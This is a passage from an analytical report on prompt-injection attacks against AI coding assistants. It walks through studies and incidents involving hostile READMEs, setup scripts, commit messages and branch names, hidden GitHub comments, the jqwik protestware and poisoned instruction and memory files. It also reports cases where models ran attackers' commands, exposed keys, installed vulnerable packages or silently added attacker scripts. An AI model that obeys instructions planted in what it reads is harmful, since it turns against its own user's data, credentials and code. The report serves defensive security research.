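| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 13.1% | 2.5% | 20.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.6% | 12.2% | 11.5% | 0.0% |

Attacks succeeded most often during test runs in every row, though for OpenCode the difference between tests (13.1%) and setup (12.2%) is negligible. Within Codex, success rates were almost the same for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The program around the model seems to have mattered more, since attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded about three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode.

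The last two rows are not a reliable safety ranking. OpenCode completed fewer tasks than Codex, and its alert rate in test runs was lower, so some of its apparent resistance may come from having run less code. The problem is more serious for Claude Code, which recorded no completed tasks in 610 runs. That is hard to believe of a widely used product, and it suggests that either the installation or the check for completed tasks was faulty. If Claude Code really was failing at everything, its low attack success rate is weak evidence of how it would behave when working normally. Its alert rate is somewhat better evidence, because the model has to detect something before it can raise an alert.

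The completion figures are also inconsistent. Zhu and colleagues report in one place that Codex with GPT-5.4 and no extra instructions completed 36.8% of its tasks, and in another that it completed 64.3%. The attack figures agree across their tables, so the discrepancy doesn't undermine the main result, but it makes it hard to judge how much safety each assistant gained by doing less.

### When the harmful step is not in the folder

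In both benchmarks, the attack depended on material that a patient reader could have found before starting the assistant. This was not possible in a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's platform for reporting flaws in generative AI.

In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) prepared a project that looked ordinary and asked Claude Code to get it running. Claude Code read the setup notes, installed what the project needed and ran into a routine error. The error message included a fix, which the setup notes also described, and Claude Code applied it. The fix triggered a harmful step that was not in the repository and came from outside during setup. That step gave the researchers, acting as the attacker, control of the computer with all the user's access, including to any passwords and access keys stored there. The terminal showed a couple of lines reporting that setup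 had gone normally.

Neither a scanner nor the model would therefore have found the harmful step, even by examining the whole repository. The attacker could also change that step at any time without touching the project, so even a review that caught it might be out of date the next day.

Hall and Engelbrecht slightly overstate the case when they say that every file in the repository passes review. The harmful step was outside the repository, but the script that fetched it was inside. An experienced reviewer might have objected to a setup script that runs whatever an outside source supplies. But legitimate installers often do something similar, so the same objection would apply to many of them.

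It is also debatable whether this counts as prompt injection, as the researchers call it, because nothing in the project had to turn Claude Code away from the user's purpose. The user wanted a working installation, and a human developer who saw the same error would probably have applied the same fix, with the same result. In that sense, the demonstration shows the old danger of running a stranger's code. The assistant adds to that danger because it goes from error to fix without the pause in which a person might wonder why the project needs this, and the user may see only that the setup worked.

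Hall and Engelbrecht don't report how many times they tried the attack or how often it failed, so their demonstration can't be compared with the benchmark rates. They mainly recommend that agents show users what a setup command will run, including the contents of any script it starts and anything that script fetches. Showing the script is feasible and would be better than showing only the command. Showing what the script will fetch is harder, because the harness may not be able to tell without running the script. They also advise developers to treat setup instructions in unfamiliar projects as untrusted code, whatever their AI tool recommends.

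Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* and The Decoder's *Claude Code runs a GitHub repo's hidden malware without verification* include no comment from the company, and eWEEK cites only Anthropic's general guidance on isolating an agent from files and the network. None mentions a fix. Because Claude Code was doing what users ask of it, there may be no single flaw to repair, and it is safer for developers to assume that the same approach could still work.

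An attacker would still have to lead someone to the project. Hall and Engelbrecht suggest this could be done with a link in a job advertisement, a tutorial or a chat message. Criminals already do this on a large scale. Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* reports that researchers at Island, a browser security company, found about 7,600 malicious repositories in a campaign called FakeGit. More than 1,400 of them posed as AI tools, agents or MCP servers. The repositories had more than 14 million recorded downloads, though not every download led to an infection. The campaign also tricked AI agents into recommending or downloading the malware, so an assistant asked to find and install a tool may follow a setup guide from a stranger the user didn't choose.

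## Commit messages, pull requests and issues

An AI assistant may read a project's commit messages, issues and pull requests as well as its README. The project's maintainers have at least accepted what the README contains, but people can post most of the discussion in issues and pull requests without anyone's approval.

A commit message is the author's note explaining a saved change, and it can contain any text. If the project belongs to someone else, a maintainer has to accept the change first, but will probably check the code more carefully than the message. Git takes the author's name from the settings on the author's own computer, so the name doesn't prove who wrote the message. Whoever creates a branch (a line of work) chooses its name.

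A pull request is a proposal to add the changes on one branch to another. It has a title, a description and a comment thread. GitLab calls it a merge request. An issue is a report of a problem or a request for a feature, and it also has a comment thread. On most public projects, anyone with an account can open either one, and the text appears without a maintainer's approval.

Cloning a repository copies its commit messages and branch names. Some assistants load the branch name and recent commits at the start of a session, and any assistant with access to Git can look up older commits, for instance to see why a line of code changed. A local assistant usually fetches issues and pull requests from the hosting site because the user has asked for a task that involves them, such as fixing a reported bug.

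### Commit messages in GitLab Duo

There is very little public evidence about commit messages themselves. The only direct test seems to be one item in a list in *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, which the security company Legit Security published in May 2025. GitLab Duo is a hosted assistant built into GitLab's website and based on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers hid instructions in merge requests, commit messages, issues and source code, and Duo responded to them in all four places. They attributed this to Duo analysing everything on the page the user was viewing.

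In their most serious demonstration, the researchers hid an instruction in the source code of a public project. When a user asked Duo an ordinary question about a file, the instruction got Duo to copy code from a private project into the web address of an image in its answer. The user's browser then requested the image, which sent the code to the researchers. Duo could reach the private project because it worked with the user's access.

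Legit Security reported the problem on 12 February 2025, and GitLab fixed it. The published fix stops Duo's answers from loading images and similar elements from outside sites. This blocks the route through which the code leaked, but would not by itself stop Duo from following planted instructions. GitLab told the researchers it had also dealt with the prompt injection, but their report doesn't explain how.

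The Duo report is weak evidence about commit messages, because it doesn't describe what the planted commit message made Duo do or how often it worked, and the theft didn't involve one. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on hosted review agents, mentions surveys that list commit messages among the possible channels, but being listed doesn't mean they were tested. Nobody appears to have published a test of commit messages on a local assistant. The Miasma worm, a real attack, used misleading commit details, but its harmful instructions were in settings files.

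Commit messages call for caution because Claude Code automatically adds recent ones to the prompt. Copilot Chat, Windsurf and Theia all followed instructions in file names that the harness had added the same way. Current models may well ignore instructions in commit messages, but until someone tests this, developers have no good reason to trust a stranger's commit message more than a stranger's README.

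### The branch name flaw in OpenAI Codex

Researchers at Phantom Labs, part of the security company BeyondTrust, found a serious flaw in how Codex handled branch names. Codex's software passed the name to a command-line program without cleaning it first, so a specially made name could run as a command without the model's involvement.

This happened in the hosted version of Codex. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) reports that OpenAI runs each task in a container, a closed-off environment on its own servers, and that Codex uses a short-lived token to reach the user's GitHub account. The planted command could steal that token. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers also found a way to keep the command from showing in Codex's interface.

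Vaughan (2026) points out in *The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* that the attacker needed permission to write to the repository. That permission is much harder to get than an account that can open an issue, so the likely attacker is a colleague or someone who has taken over a colleague's account.

Phantom Labs reported the problems to OpenAI in December 2025 and published its findings the following March. OpenAI responded with stricter input checks, escaping and controls on tokens, according to TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'*. In a statement included in MEA Tech Watch's *AI Coding Agent Flaw Exposed*, BeyondTrust confirms that OpenAI has fixed all the reported problems.

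Escaping made no difference to the file names in Copilot Chat, but it helped here because a command-line program, not a model, was acting on the branch name. A branch name can do harm through a program or a model, so a harness has to clean it for the programs that use it and treat it as untrusted text for the model.

Vaughan lists Codex's command-line tool and editor extension among the affected products, presumably because people can start hosted tasks from them. If a local assistant made the same mistake, the command would run on the user's own computer.

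### Hosted agents and laptops

Many projects now run hosted agents that start work whenever someone posts an issue or a pull request. In April 2026, researcher Aonan Guan described the "Comment and Control" attack, in which text posted on GitHub caused three hosted agents, from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, to leak credentials. Anthropic's and Google's agents started work automatically, but GitHub's started only after the victim assigned it the attacker's issue. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings, but GitHub called the problem a known architectural limitation. Guan says the changes Anthropic and Google made leave the underlying weakness in place, so related attacks may still work.

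When an agent starts automatically, a stranger can trigger it at any time, usually with nobody watching. A local assistant reads an issue only after its user has given it a reason to, and it may ask for approval before acting on it, so the laptop is safer in that respect. But a hosted agent typically works on a temporary machine with credentials for one project, whereas a laptop may hold private documents, passwords and keys to everything its owner works on.

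*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) cites a May 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which a malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to leak private ones. The agent had fetched the issue through GitHub's MCP server, which a local assistant can also use. The attacker needed no access to the private repositories because the agent already had it.

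Isbarov and colleagues observe that the most advanced models increasingly resist instructions in the text of pull requests and issues. They tested hosted agents in real GitHub projects created for the purpose, and the more consequential attacks came through instruction files.

### How Nakibly and Babo counted hidden instructions

To find out what people post outside demonstrations, Nakibly and Babo of the security company Radware examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub. These included every public issue and pull request that people and programs created from June to September 2026, about 95 million in total. The rest, posted from late August 2025 onwards, came from an incomplete public archive.

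The study covered only text that is hidden from people but not from agents. GitHub lets writers include comments that it stores with a post but doesn't display, and projects have long used them for harmless purposes, such as instructions for filling out a form. An agent that fetches the raw text receives these comments too, so a maintainer and the maintainer's agent can read different versions of the same bug report.

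The researchers had first tried searching for suspicious phrases. In a month of GitHub activity, 116 of the 123 matches left after initial filtering were false alarms. Many were ordinary English, and others came from people discussing or testing prompt injection.

A search for hidden text instead returned 4.9 million posts. A fast model, GPT-5.6 Luna, flagged 34,448 of them as possibly addressed to an AI agent. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reviewed those posts with more context and kept 13,141.

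Many projects provide a template for new issues and pull requests. GitHub copies the template, including any hidden guidance, into each new post, so the guidance looks as if the poster wrote it. Nakibly and Babo next compared the hidden text in each post with every version of the project's templates since August 2025. They removed 7,890 posts, or 60%, whose hidden text came entirely from a template.

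People then reviewed all 5,251 remaining posts and kept 2,281, about 16 for every million posts examined. This review mattered most for attacks. The models had labelled 1,019 posts as attacks, but only 32 of those labels were right. The reviewers found 11 more attacks among posts that the models had put in a milder category. A project that relied on such a model to detect attacks would have had about 30 false alarms for each attack it correctly flagged.

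The researchers also scanned the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars, which are GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. They found text for AI agents hidden in 107 of them.

### Four uses of hidden text

Most of the hidden text was unrelated to attacks. Nakibly and Babo sorted it into four uses. The table shows post and repository counts in separate columns.

| Use | Issues, pull requests and comments | Repositories with such text in the README |
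|---|---|---|
| Projects coordinating their own agents | 1,519 | 0 |
| Content override | 374 | 80 |
| Defence | 345 | 23 |
| Attack | 43 | 4 |
| Total | 2,281 | 107 |

Two thirds of the posts came from projects coordinating their own agents. In one system, several agents look for work in the same list of issues. To take an issue, an agent posts a hidden claim, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the issue. Coordination posts grew about fivefold between June and September 2026, from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and pull requests.

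The researchers found 47 notes in 10 projects that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment can post a similar note, and a forged one might get harmful code accepted. The researchers didn't examine whether the projects' software checks who wrote a note, and they saw no attack that copied the format of a project's real notes.

Content override means steering what someone's AI writes. Often a team is setting preferences for its own AI reviewer, and 43 of the posts only asked for reviews in Japanese. A small share is advertising. One project asks every agent to add its promotional header to files, even in other people's projects. A local assistant that obeyed would put a stranger's advertisement in its user's work, so content override can be close to an attack.

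Defensive text restricts other people's agents or gets them to identify themselves. The most common kind is an instruction not to fill in the part of a pull request where a person vouches for the work. A few examples are traps, such as a request to add robot symbols to the title, which reveals that an agent wrote the pull request.

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it is meant to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests, whoever wrote it. They found 43 attacks, or one for every 3.3 million posts. Of these, 19 were meant to obtain secrets such as access tokens, and 16 were meant to get an agent to do something else for the attacker's benefit. The other eight were meant to fake the agent's own decision, for example that an issue had passed a check.

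Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, most often one that sorts new issues. These would probably have little effect on an assistant on an unrelated person's computer. The other 19 addressed any coding agent that read the post, which would include a local assistant. Only three of these 19 sought secrets, according to the researchers' list. Eleven of the remaining 16 were nearly identical posts by one account that tried to get agents to promote its projects by starring and following them.

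Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works, and several targeted companies that pay for reports of flaws. Nakibly and Babo still count these as attacks, reasonably, because such services can also receive real passwords.

On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Of the nine others, seven had disappeared along with the repositories of the account that posted them. Only one targeted project had removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text. A user who asks an assistant to look through old bug reports may therefore expose it to an attack in an issue that a maintainer closed months ago.

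### Would the attacks have worked?

Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five models. Each model received the post, a short description of its job, such as labelling issues, and simulated tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The researchers recorded which actions the model requested but carried out none of them. They ran each post once as written and once without the hidden comments, to discount actions the model would have taken anyway.

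| Model | Followed the attack | Returned no answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, did worst, complying with 8 of the 43 attacks (19%). In four of those cases it ran commands that the attacker wanted or revealed details of its surroundings, and in the other four it applied the attacker's labels. This result matters because developers tend to choose small, fast models for jobs that run on every new issue.

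The other four models never complied, which is encouraging but not conclusive. Each model faced each attack only once, and zero out of 43 is still compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 7%. Attacks that needed several steps were judged only on the first step. Most of the attacks were also not very sophisticated, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle a patient attacker who keeps adjusting a text until it works.

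The models also differed in how much a user would have learned about the attack. Claude Sonnet 5.5 pointed it out in 24 cases and returned no answer in 16. An empty answer stops the attack, but the work is left undone and the user doesn't learn why. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in about half the cases and never mentioned an attack. GPT-5.6 Terra usually did the task and ignored the planted text without mentioning it. That is fine for the user at the time, but the text stays in place, where the next agent could read it.

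With the hidden comments removed, no model complied with any attack. This was almost inevitable, since the comments contained the instructions. Filtering hidden text would therefore have stopped these 43 attacks. The result doesn't show that filtering would stop an attacker who put instructions in visible text, because the researchers had found these attacks by their hidden text.

The simulated tools are another limitation. Isbarov and colleagues compared three well-known simulated tests with real runs on hosted agents. Of the 14 attacks that succeeded in the real runs, one simulation missed ten and the other two missed all 14, mainly because simulated commands returned nothing where a real machine would have returned a credential. Nakibly and Babo avoided part of this problem by counting what a model requested instead of what it obtained. Their 19% still measures a model on its own. A real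 harness might block some of those requests, or it might give the model more chances to do harm because a real machine has more to find.

### What the count leaves out

The count covers only hidden text. It omits visible instructions in titles and descriptions, and all commit messages, source code and instruction files. Nakibly and Babo therefore describe their figures as lower limits. Their archive also held only a small part of the comments on GitHub, and projects' own agents do much of their coordinating in comments.

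The screening models may also have missed attacks. Human reviewers could correct false alarms but never saw what the models had passed over. GPT-5.6 Luna, which did the first round of screening, was also the only model in the replay that followed the attackers' instructions. The researchers told it to treat the text purely as data, which should have helped, but they couldn't measure how many attacks it missed.

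These omissions matter most for READMEs, where finding only four repositories in two million doesn't show that the risk is low. Kao and colleagues planted their instructions in the ordinary, visible text of setup guides, where they worked in up to 85% of runs, and this count would have missed all of them. It would also have missed harmful code in a setup script, which needs no hidden text.

Nakibly and Babo also scanned the READMEs of 250,000 repositories created in one week of October 2026, in case attackers preferred new and obscure projects. They found no attacks and concluded that "obscure new repositories are not where attackers operate", but the sample was too small to support that. At the rate they found among popular repositories, one in 500,000, a sample of that size would contain half an attack on average, so finding none was the most likely outcome even if new repositories were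 no safer than popular ones. The FakeGit campaign shows that attackers do set up projects to catch strangers, though they don't seem to rely on hidden notes to AI agents.

The count better supports a narrower conclusion: hidden instructions to agents exist in real projects, a few are hostile, and as of late 2026 a user who asks an assistant to read a random issue is very unlikely to encounter one. The risk is higher for prominent projects. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were on projects owned by six organisations, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

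### Instructions planted by a project's own maintainers

An outsider who posts a hostile issue is easy to recognise as an attacker, but maintainers normally write the READMEs that visitors' agents read. Of the four README attacks that Nakibly and Babo found, two were duplicates in renamed copies of the other two projects. In one of the original projects, the lead developer had hidden an instruction for AI models to buy a digital token. The other attack was an instruction for coding agents to carry out a long installation and training process without asking the user to confirm anything. Its author may only have wanted to save users trouble, but an agent that followed it would skip the approvals that protect them.

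In a better-known case, Johannes Link, the maintainer of the Java testing library jqwik, planted an instruction for AI agents to delete code in version 1.10.0, released on 25 May 2026. The library printed the instruction every time someone ran tests, together with control characters that erased it from an interactive terminal. An assistant that captured the output as text still received the whole instruction.

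Nesbitt (2026), in *protestware for coding agents*, places the new jqwik release in a tradition of protest by software maintainers. In 2022, the maintainer of a package called node-ipc made it overwrite files on computers with Russian or Belarusian addresses. That package did the damage itself, whereas the jqwik release only printed text and could do harm only if an agent treated the text as a command. Nesbitt knows of no earlier protest whose message was meant for a program.

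Ordinary security tools were unlikely to catch it, because they look for things such as unexpected network connections or changes to files, and the new version did nothing of that sort. Checks on the package's origin didn't help either, because the real maintainer had released it in the normal way. Few people read the changes in a minor update to a testing library, but Nesbitt notes that anyone who did could see what this one did, because the source code and the commit message were in plain view.

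Two days after the release, a Java developer noticed an odd line in the logs of an automated test run, took the package apart and reported what he found. Slashdot's *Fed Up With Vibe Coders, Dev Sneaks Data-Nuking Prompt Injection* identifies him as Ramon Batllet. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) reports that, in the documented case, Claude Code flagged the instruction the first time it ran the tests, refused to follow it and traced it to the library.

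The AI Now Institute wrote that other agents did not stop, but actual losses are hard to find. Snyk, a security company, judged that the real impact was limited. Link maintains that there is no evidence the instruction ever worked.

Link doesn't accept that he did anything underhand. He considers generative AI unethical and had already barred AI-generated contributions to the project. In *The Jqwik Anti-AI Affair* (2026), he writes that the release notes and user guide warned that AI coding agents should not use jqwik. Snyk reports that the original release notes did not mention the hidden behaviour and that Link added a mention after complaints. Both accounts can be true, because Link could have warned against agents using jqwik without disclosing that the library would instruct them to delete files.

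The instruction also went further than keeping agents away from Link's own work, because it covered tests that belonged to the people who had written them with jqwik. HD Moore, chief executive of the security company runZero, told reporters that this "just seems mean" and also objected to the concealment, according to TechSpot. By Nakibly and Babo's definition, the instruction was an attack regardless of Link's motive, because it tried to turn an agent against its user.

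Link softened the text in version 1.10.1. The new text tells agents not to use the library and to disregard its test results, and it stays visible unless the user chooses to hide it. This is closer to the defensive notes in other projects, but an assistant that disregarded the test results could leave a real fault in the user's program even though a test had revealed it.

Most of the people affected were working in their own projects, which they had good reason to trust, and had never opened jqwik's own folder. The instruction arrived in an update to jqwik, a library their projects used. Batllet's copy came through Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes such updates automatically. If a trust dialog had asked these users whether they trusted the folder's authors, those authors would have been the users themselves.

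## Instruction files written for the assistant

The jqwik instruction reached agents in test output, where a model has good reason to doubt an order. A model has much less reason to doubt an instruction file, because the file exists to tell assistants what to do.

### What the files are for

Anthropic advises developers to put in CLAUDE.md whatever they would otherwise have to explain in every session, such as build commands, coding conventions and the project's layout. Its sample rules are routine, such as indenting code by two spaces or running the tests before committing a change. Claude Code can also analyse the code and draft the file.

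AGENTS.md became a formal format only in August 2025, according to *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a count from the format's website of more than 60,000 public repositories with an instruction file.

Projects don't always maintain these files carefully. Shanto and colleagues found that 42.2% of the more popular repositories with any instruction file had two or more formats. Of the 386 pairs of corresponding sections they compared, 16.1% gave divergent guidance. In the location-tracking application Dawarich, for example, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md name different tools for checking JavaScript formatting. About 40% of the files whose history the researchers analysed had only one recorded change. Some of the differences may be deliberate, but maintainers who overlook a contradiction about formatting could also overlook a sentence that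 an outsider slipped into a pull request.

### Why assistants give them extra weight

Claude Code and Codex both give instruction files the same rank as the user's request. When Claude Code condenses a long conversation, it also rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and adds it again, but it keeps only the parts of a README that the summary preserves.

An assistant may follow a project's instruction file over the user's own standing instructions. Codex puts the project's guidance after the user's, and OpenAI explains that later text overrides earlier text. In Claude Code, neither overrides the other, and Anthropic warns that the model may follow either one if they conflict. A project file written by a stranger could therefore lead the assistant to break a user's rule, such as one against installing software without asking.

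Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, though in practice models usually do. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task on average when the instruction file mentioned it, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. The gap was similar for project-specific tools.

Assistants are meant to follow these files, but this becomes a problem when a file comes with a stranger's project. The harness accurately labels the text as the project's instructions, so even a hostile command in AGENTS.md appears where commands belong.

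Claude Code has a few safeguards around these files. It removes hidden comments from CLAUDE.md before loading it, although the model sees them if it later opens the file itself. If a project's file imports another file from outside the folder, Claude Code asks the user first. Anthropic says this protects against files that other people commit to a shared project. In interactive sessions, Claude Code also prints a line when it loads AGENTS.md because there is no CLAUDE.md. The line gives the file's location but not its contents, so the user has to open the file to read the instructions.

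### Pillar's invisible instructions

On 18 March 2025, the security company Pillar Security disclosed an attack called the "Rules File Backdoor" in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025). The attack hid instructions in a file of coding rules, using characters from Unicode, the standard for encoding text, that are invisible on screen. A person who opened the file saw an ordinary list of rules, but the model also received the hidden instructions.

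In the demonstration, a user asked Cursor, an AI code editor, for a simple web page. Cursor produced a page that loaded a script from a site the attacker controlled, and its reply didn't mention the script. Pillar showed the same attack on GitHub Copilot. Developers often copy rule files from public collections, and the hidden characters were also invisible on the GitHub page where maintainers review pull requests. Pillar did not report how often the attack failed.

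Pillar contacted Cursor on 26 February 2025, and Cursor replied on 6 March that users were responsible for managing the risk. Cursor maintained that position two days later, after Pillar had sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub replied on 12 March, the day of the report, that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.

GitHub's argument is stronger than it may sound, because the script was visible in the finished page, where a developer reading the code could have found it. But the argument applies only to attacks that leave something to review. When a planted instruction makes an assistant run a command, the harm may be done before anyone has reviewed anything.

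On 1 May 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its website now shows a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text, and referred readers to Pillar's research. It recommended opening such a file in an editor that displays the hidden characters, as VS Code does by default. The warning solves much of the problem for maintainers who review files on the site, but it doesn't help someone who clones the project and starts an assistant in a terminal. It also doesn't remove the hidden text from what the model reads.

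The disclosure is now mainly of historical interest. Nakibly and Babo found that hidden attacks of any kind were rare, although they did not search instruction files. More importantly, an attacker may not need to hide anything, because many users never open the file.

### The 314 tests of Cursor and Copilot

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, tested how often a rule file could get an editor to run an attacker's commands. They used an open library of security tests to build 314 planted instructions, all in visible text, covering 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack methods. They put each instruction into otherwise genuine rule files from a popular public collection and paired every rule file with a suitable real project.

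In every test, the user asked the assistant to refactor the code (tidy it up without changing what it does) in line with the rules. The researchers switched on automatic approval and removed all restrictions on commands. They ran each test once, with a three-minute limit.

Cursor in "Auto" mode, which chooses the model for the user, carried out 66.9% to 84.1% of the attacks, depending on the project. The table compares the two editors on a single TypeScript project.

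| Editor | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% (76.8% elsewhere in the paper) |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The editor mattered at least as much as the model. Gemini did worse than Claude in Cursor and better in Copilot, so the results don't support a ranking of the two models. With Gemini, Copilot ran some command in almost nine tests out of ten, but more often an ordinary one than the planted one, so it wasn't safer just because it did less.

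An attack counted as successful if the editor ran a command that partly matched the expected one, even if the attack was never completed. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 89.6% of the successes had carried out the whole malicious action. At that rate, the top figure of 84.1% would fall to about 75%.

The figure also mixes very different actions. Attacks in the "discovery" category, such as listing the computer's settings, succeeded 91.1% of the time in Cursor's Auto mode. A developer might ask for the same thing while debugging, so the model had little reason to refuse. The rate was 68.2% for attempts to get passwords and keys, and 55.6% for attempts to send data out, although the latter rate is based on only nine different instructions. These lower but still alarming rates are the better guide to serious harm.

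The attacks' success depended much more on the text around the planted instruction than on the user's request. In a smaller test with 20 of the attacks, between 15 and 19 succeeded with each of five user requests, including requests that never mentioned the rule file. When the researchers varied the text around the planted instruction, the number of successes ranged from 0 to 19. Any single success rate therefore reflects the wording the researchers chose, and an attacker's success rate could be much lower or higher depending on their skill and patience.

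The study used automatic approval, and the most obvious objection is that a user who had to approve each command would have stopped some of these attacks. Liu and colleagues reply that many developers turn approvals off. They also tested whether the editor would write the harmful commands into the project's source code, where they would run the next time the developer started the program. It did so in 277 of 314 tests (88.2%). An approval prompt would then show only an ordinary command, as with a poisoned test suite.

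The models date from the first half of 2025, and their makers have since replaced them several times, so the percentages apply to product versions that few people still use.

### What newer models did

Later research has found more mixed results, though it measures other things. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested in October 2026 whether a hostile instruction file leads agents to write insecure code. The files came in a mild and a forceful version. Both presented leaving out safety checks as good engineering practice, without ever asking for a vulnerability. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with two Chinese models, each attempted 36 programming tasks with and without the files.

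The share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent direction. In 30 of 204 comparisons, only one of the two solutions was secure. In 15 of those 30, it was the one written without the hostile file; a consistent effect would have produced an uneven split. But with one attempt per task, only a shift of six or more tasks would have been distinguishable from chance, so the study rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

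Claude Code also named the file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it explained that it had left out certain checks because of an instruction in CLAUDE.md and warned that malformed input could now cause a fault, so a developer who read the message would have known what to fix. OpenCode almost never mentioned the file in its final messages, even when the model had called it an attack in its reasoning. Recognising the attack didn't reliably make the code safer either. Of the 18 sessions where the model recognised it, three produced insecure code where the version written without the file was secure, and two did the reverse.

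Claude Code's openness is an improvement on Cursor's silence in 2025, but the cases differ because Pillar's hidden text included an instruction not to mention the change. Claude Code might also be less open if it read a file like that.

None of this shows that current models would refuse the commands in Liu and colleagues' tests, because a model might treat a request to leave out a safety check differently from a request to send out a password.

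### Instructions that stay in the folder

An assistant rereads its instruction files at the start of every session, so a planted line can affect each session until someone deletes it. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied this with a made-up user whose folder held both software projects and personal finance notes. Besides the main instruction file, the folder contained files of preferences and background knowledge that the assistant could consult and update as its memory.

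The researchers planted three instructions for the assistant, each in a different file. The first was to add code to new programs to read and display the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers. The second was to install an outdated software package with known flaws. The third was to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money. The user then made an ordinary request, such as adding a search algorithm to a project.

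They tested each combination ten times in a single session. In separate trials, they ran three sessions in a row, with an unrelated task in the middle, and checked whether the planted text was still in the files at the end. In the table, "followed" refers to the single session and "remained" refers to the end of the third session.

| Model | Key code: followed | Key code: remained | Old package: followed | Old package: remained | Credit card: followed | Credit card: remained |
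|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never wrote the code that exposed the key. But they usually installed the old package, which looks like routine setup, and GPT-5.5 recommended the credit card every time. Better models seem to have become good at spotting plainly malicious instructions. An instruction that could pass for a user's preference is harder to spot, because its text may contain nothing suspicious.

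Ten trials give only a rough estimate. Haiku exposed the key in 80% of the single sessions but in 60% of the opening sessions of the longer trials, even though the setup was the same. The paper's label "credential exfiltration" is too strong, because the planted code displayed the key but did not send it to anyone.

An assistant can refuse an instruction and still leave it in the file. Opus ignored the credit card rule, told the user that it looked like an injection and offered to delete it. The rule was still there at the end of nine trials out of ten. That restraint is defensible, because most people don't want an assistant deleting their instructions on its own judgement, but it leaves the text for the next session, which might use a weaker model. The two GPT models usually deleted the instruction about the key and replaced it with a rule against such requests. GPT-5.2 never installed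 the outdated package, but in one documented case it made things worse by copying the instruction about it into AGENTS.md, the most trusted file in the folder.

Planted text can also spread into the assistant's own work. Haiku's rate for the key code rose from 60% in the first session to 100% in the last. Gadgil and colleagues attribute this to the program it had written earlier, which made the harmful code look like established practice in the project. Anyone cleaning up after such an attack therefore has to check what the assistant has written as well as the instruction file. Haiku's rate for installing the package fell from 80% to 10% between sessions, but mainly because the package was already there, so the drop is not good evidence of greater caution.

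The study followed the effect for only three sessions, so how long it would last in ordinary use is unknown. It also started with the hostile text already in place. The researchers could not reliably get an agent to write such text into its own memory from outside material. That step is unnecessary when the instruction file comes with a cloned project or when the user copies it from an online collection.

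Ordinary malware can also alter an assistant's instruction files. Gadgil and colleagues cite a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's memory files and one of its hooks. The changes affected every project on the computer. Anthropic blocked this method in version 2.1.50.

Claude Code also writes notes for itself, using a separate system that the study did not test. Claude Code stores them outside the project and keeps a separate set for each repository, which should stop a note made in one project from loading in another. The feature is on by default, and users can read or delete the notes.

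### What ignoring the files would cost

A simple defence would be for assistants to ignore instruction files in projects the user doesn't trust. They would lose whatever help the files provide, but the measured benefit is small.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects. Instruction files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance, and increased costs by up to 19%. Model-written files slightly lowered the success rate and increased costs by 20% to 23%. The agents followed the instructions and did more testing and exploration as a result, but this rarely turned a failure into a success.

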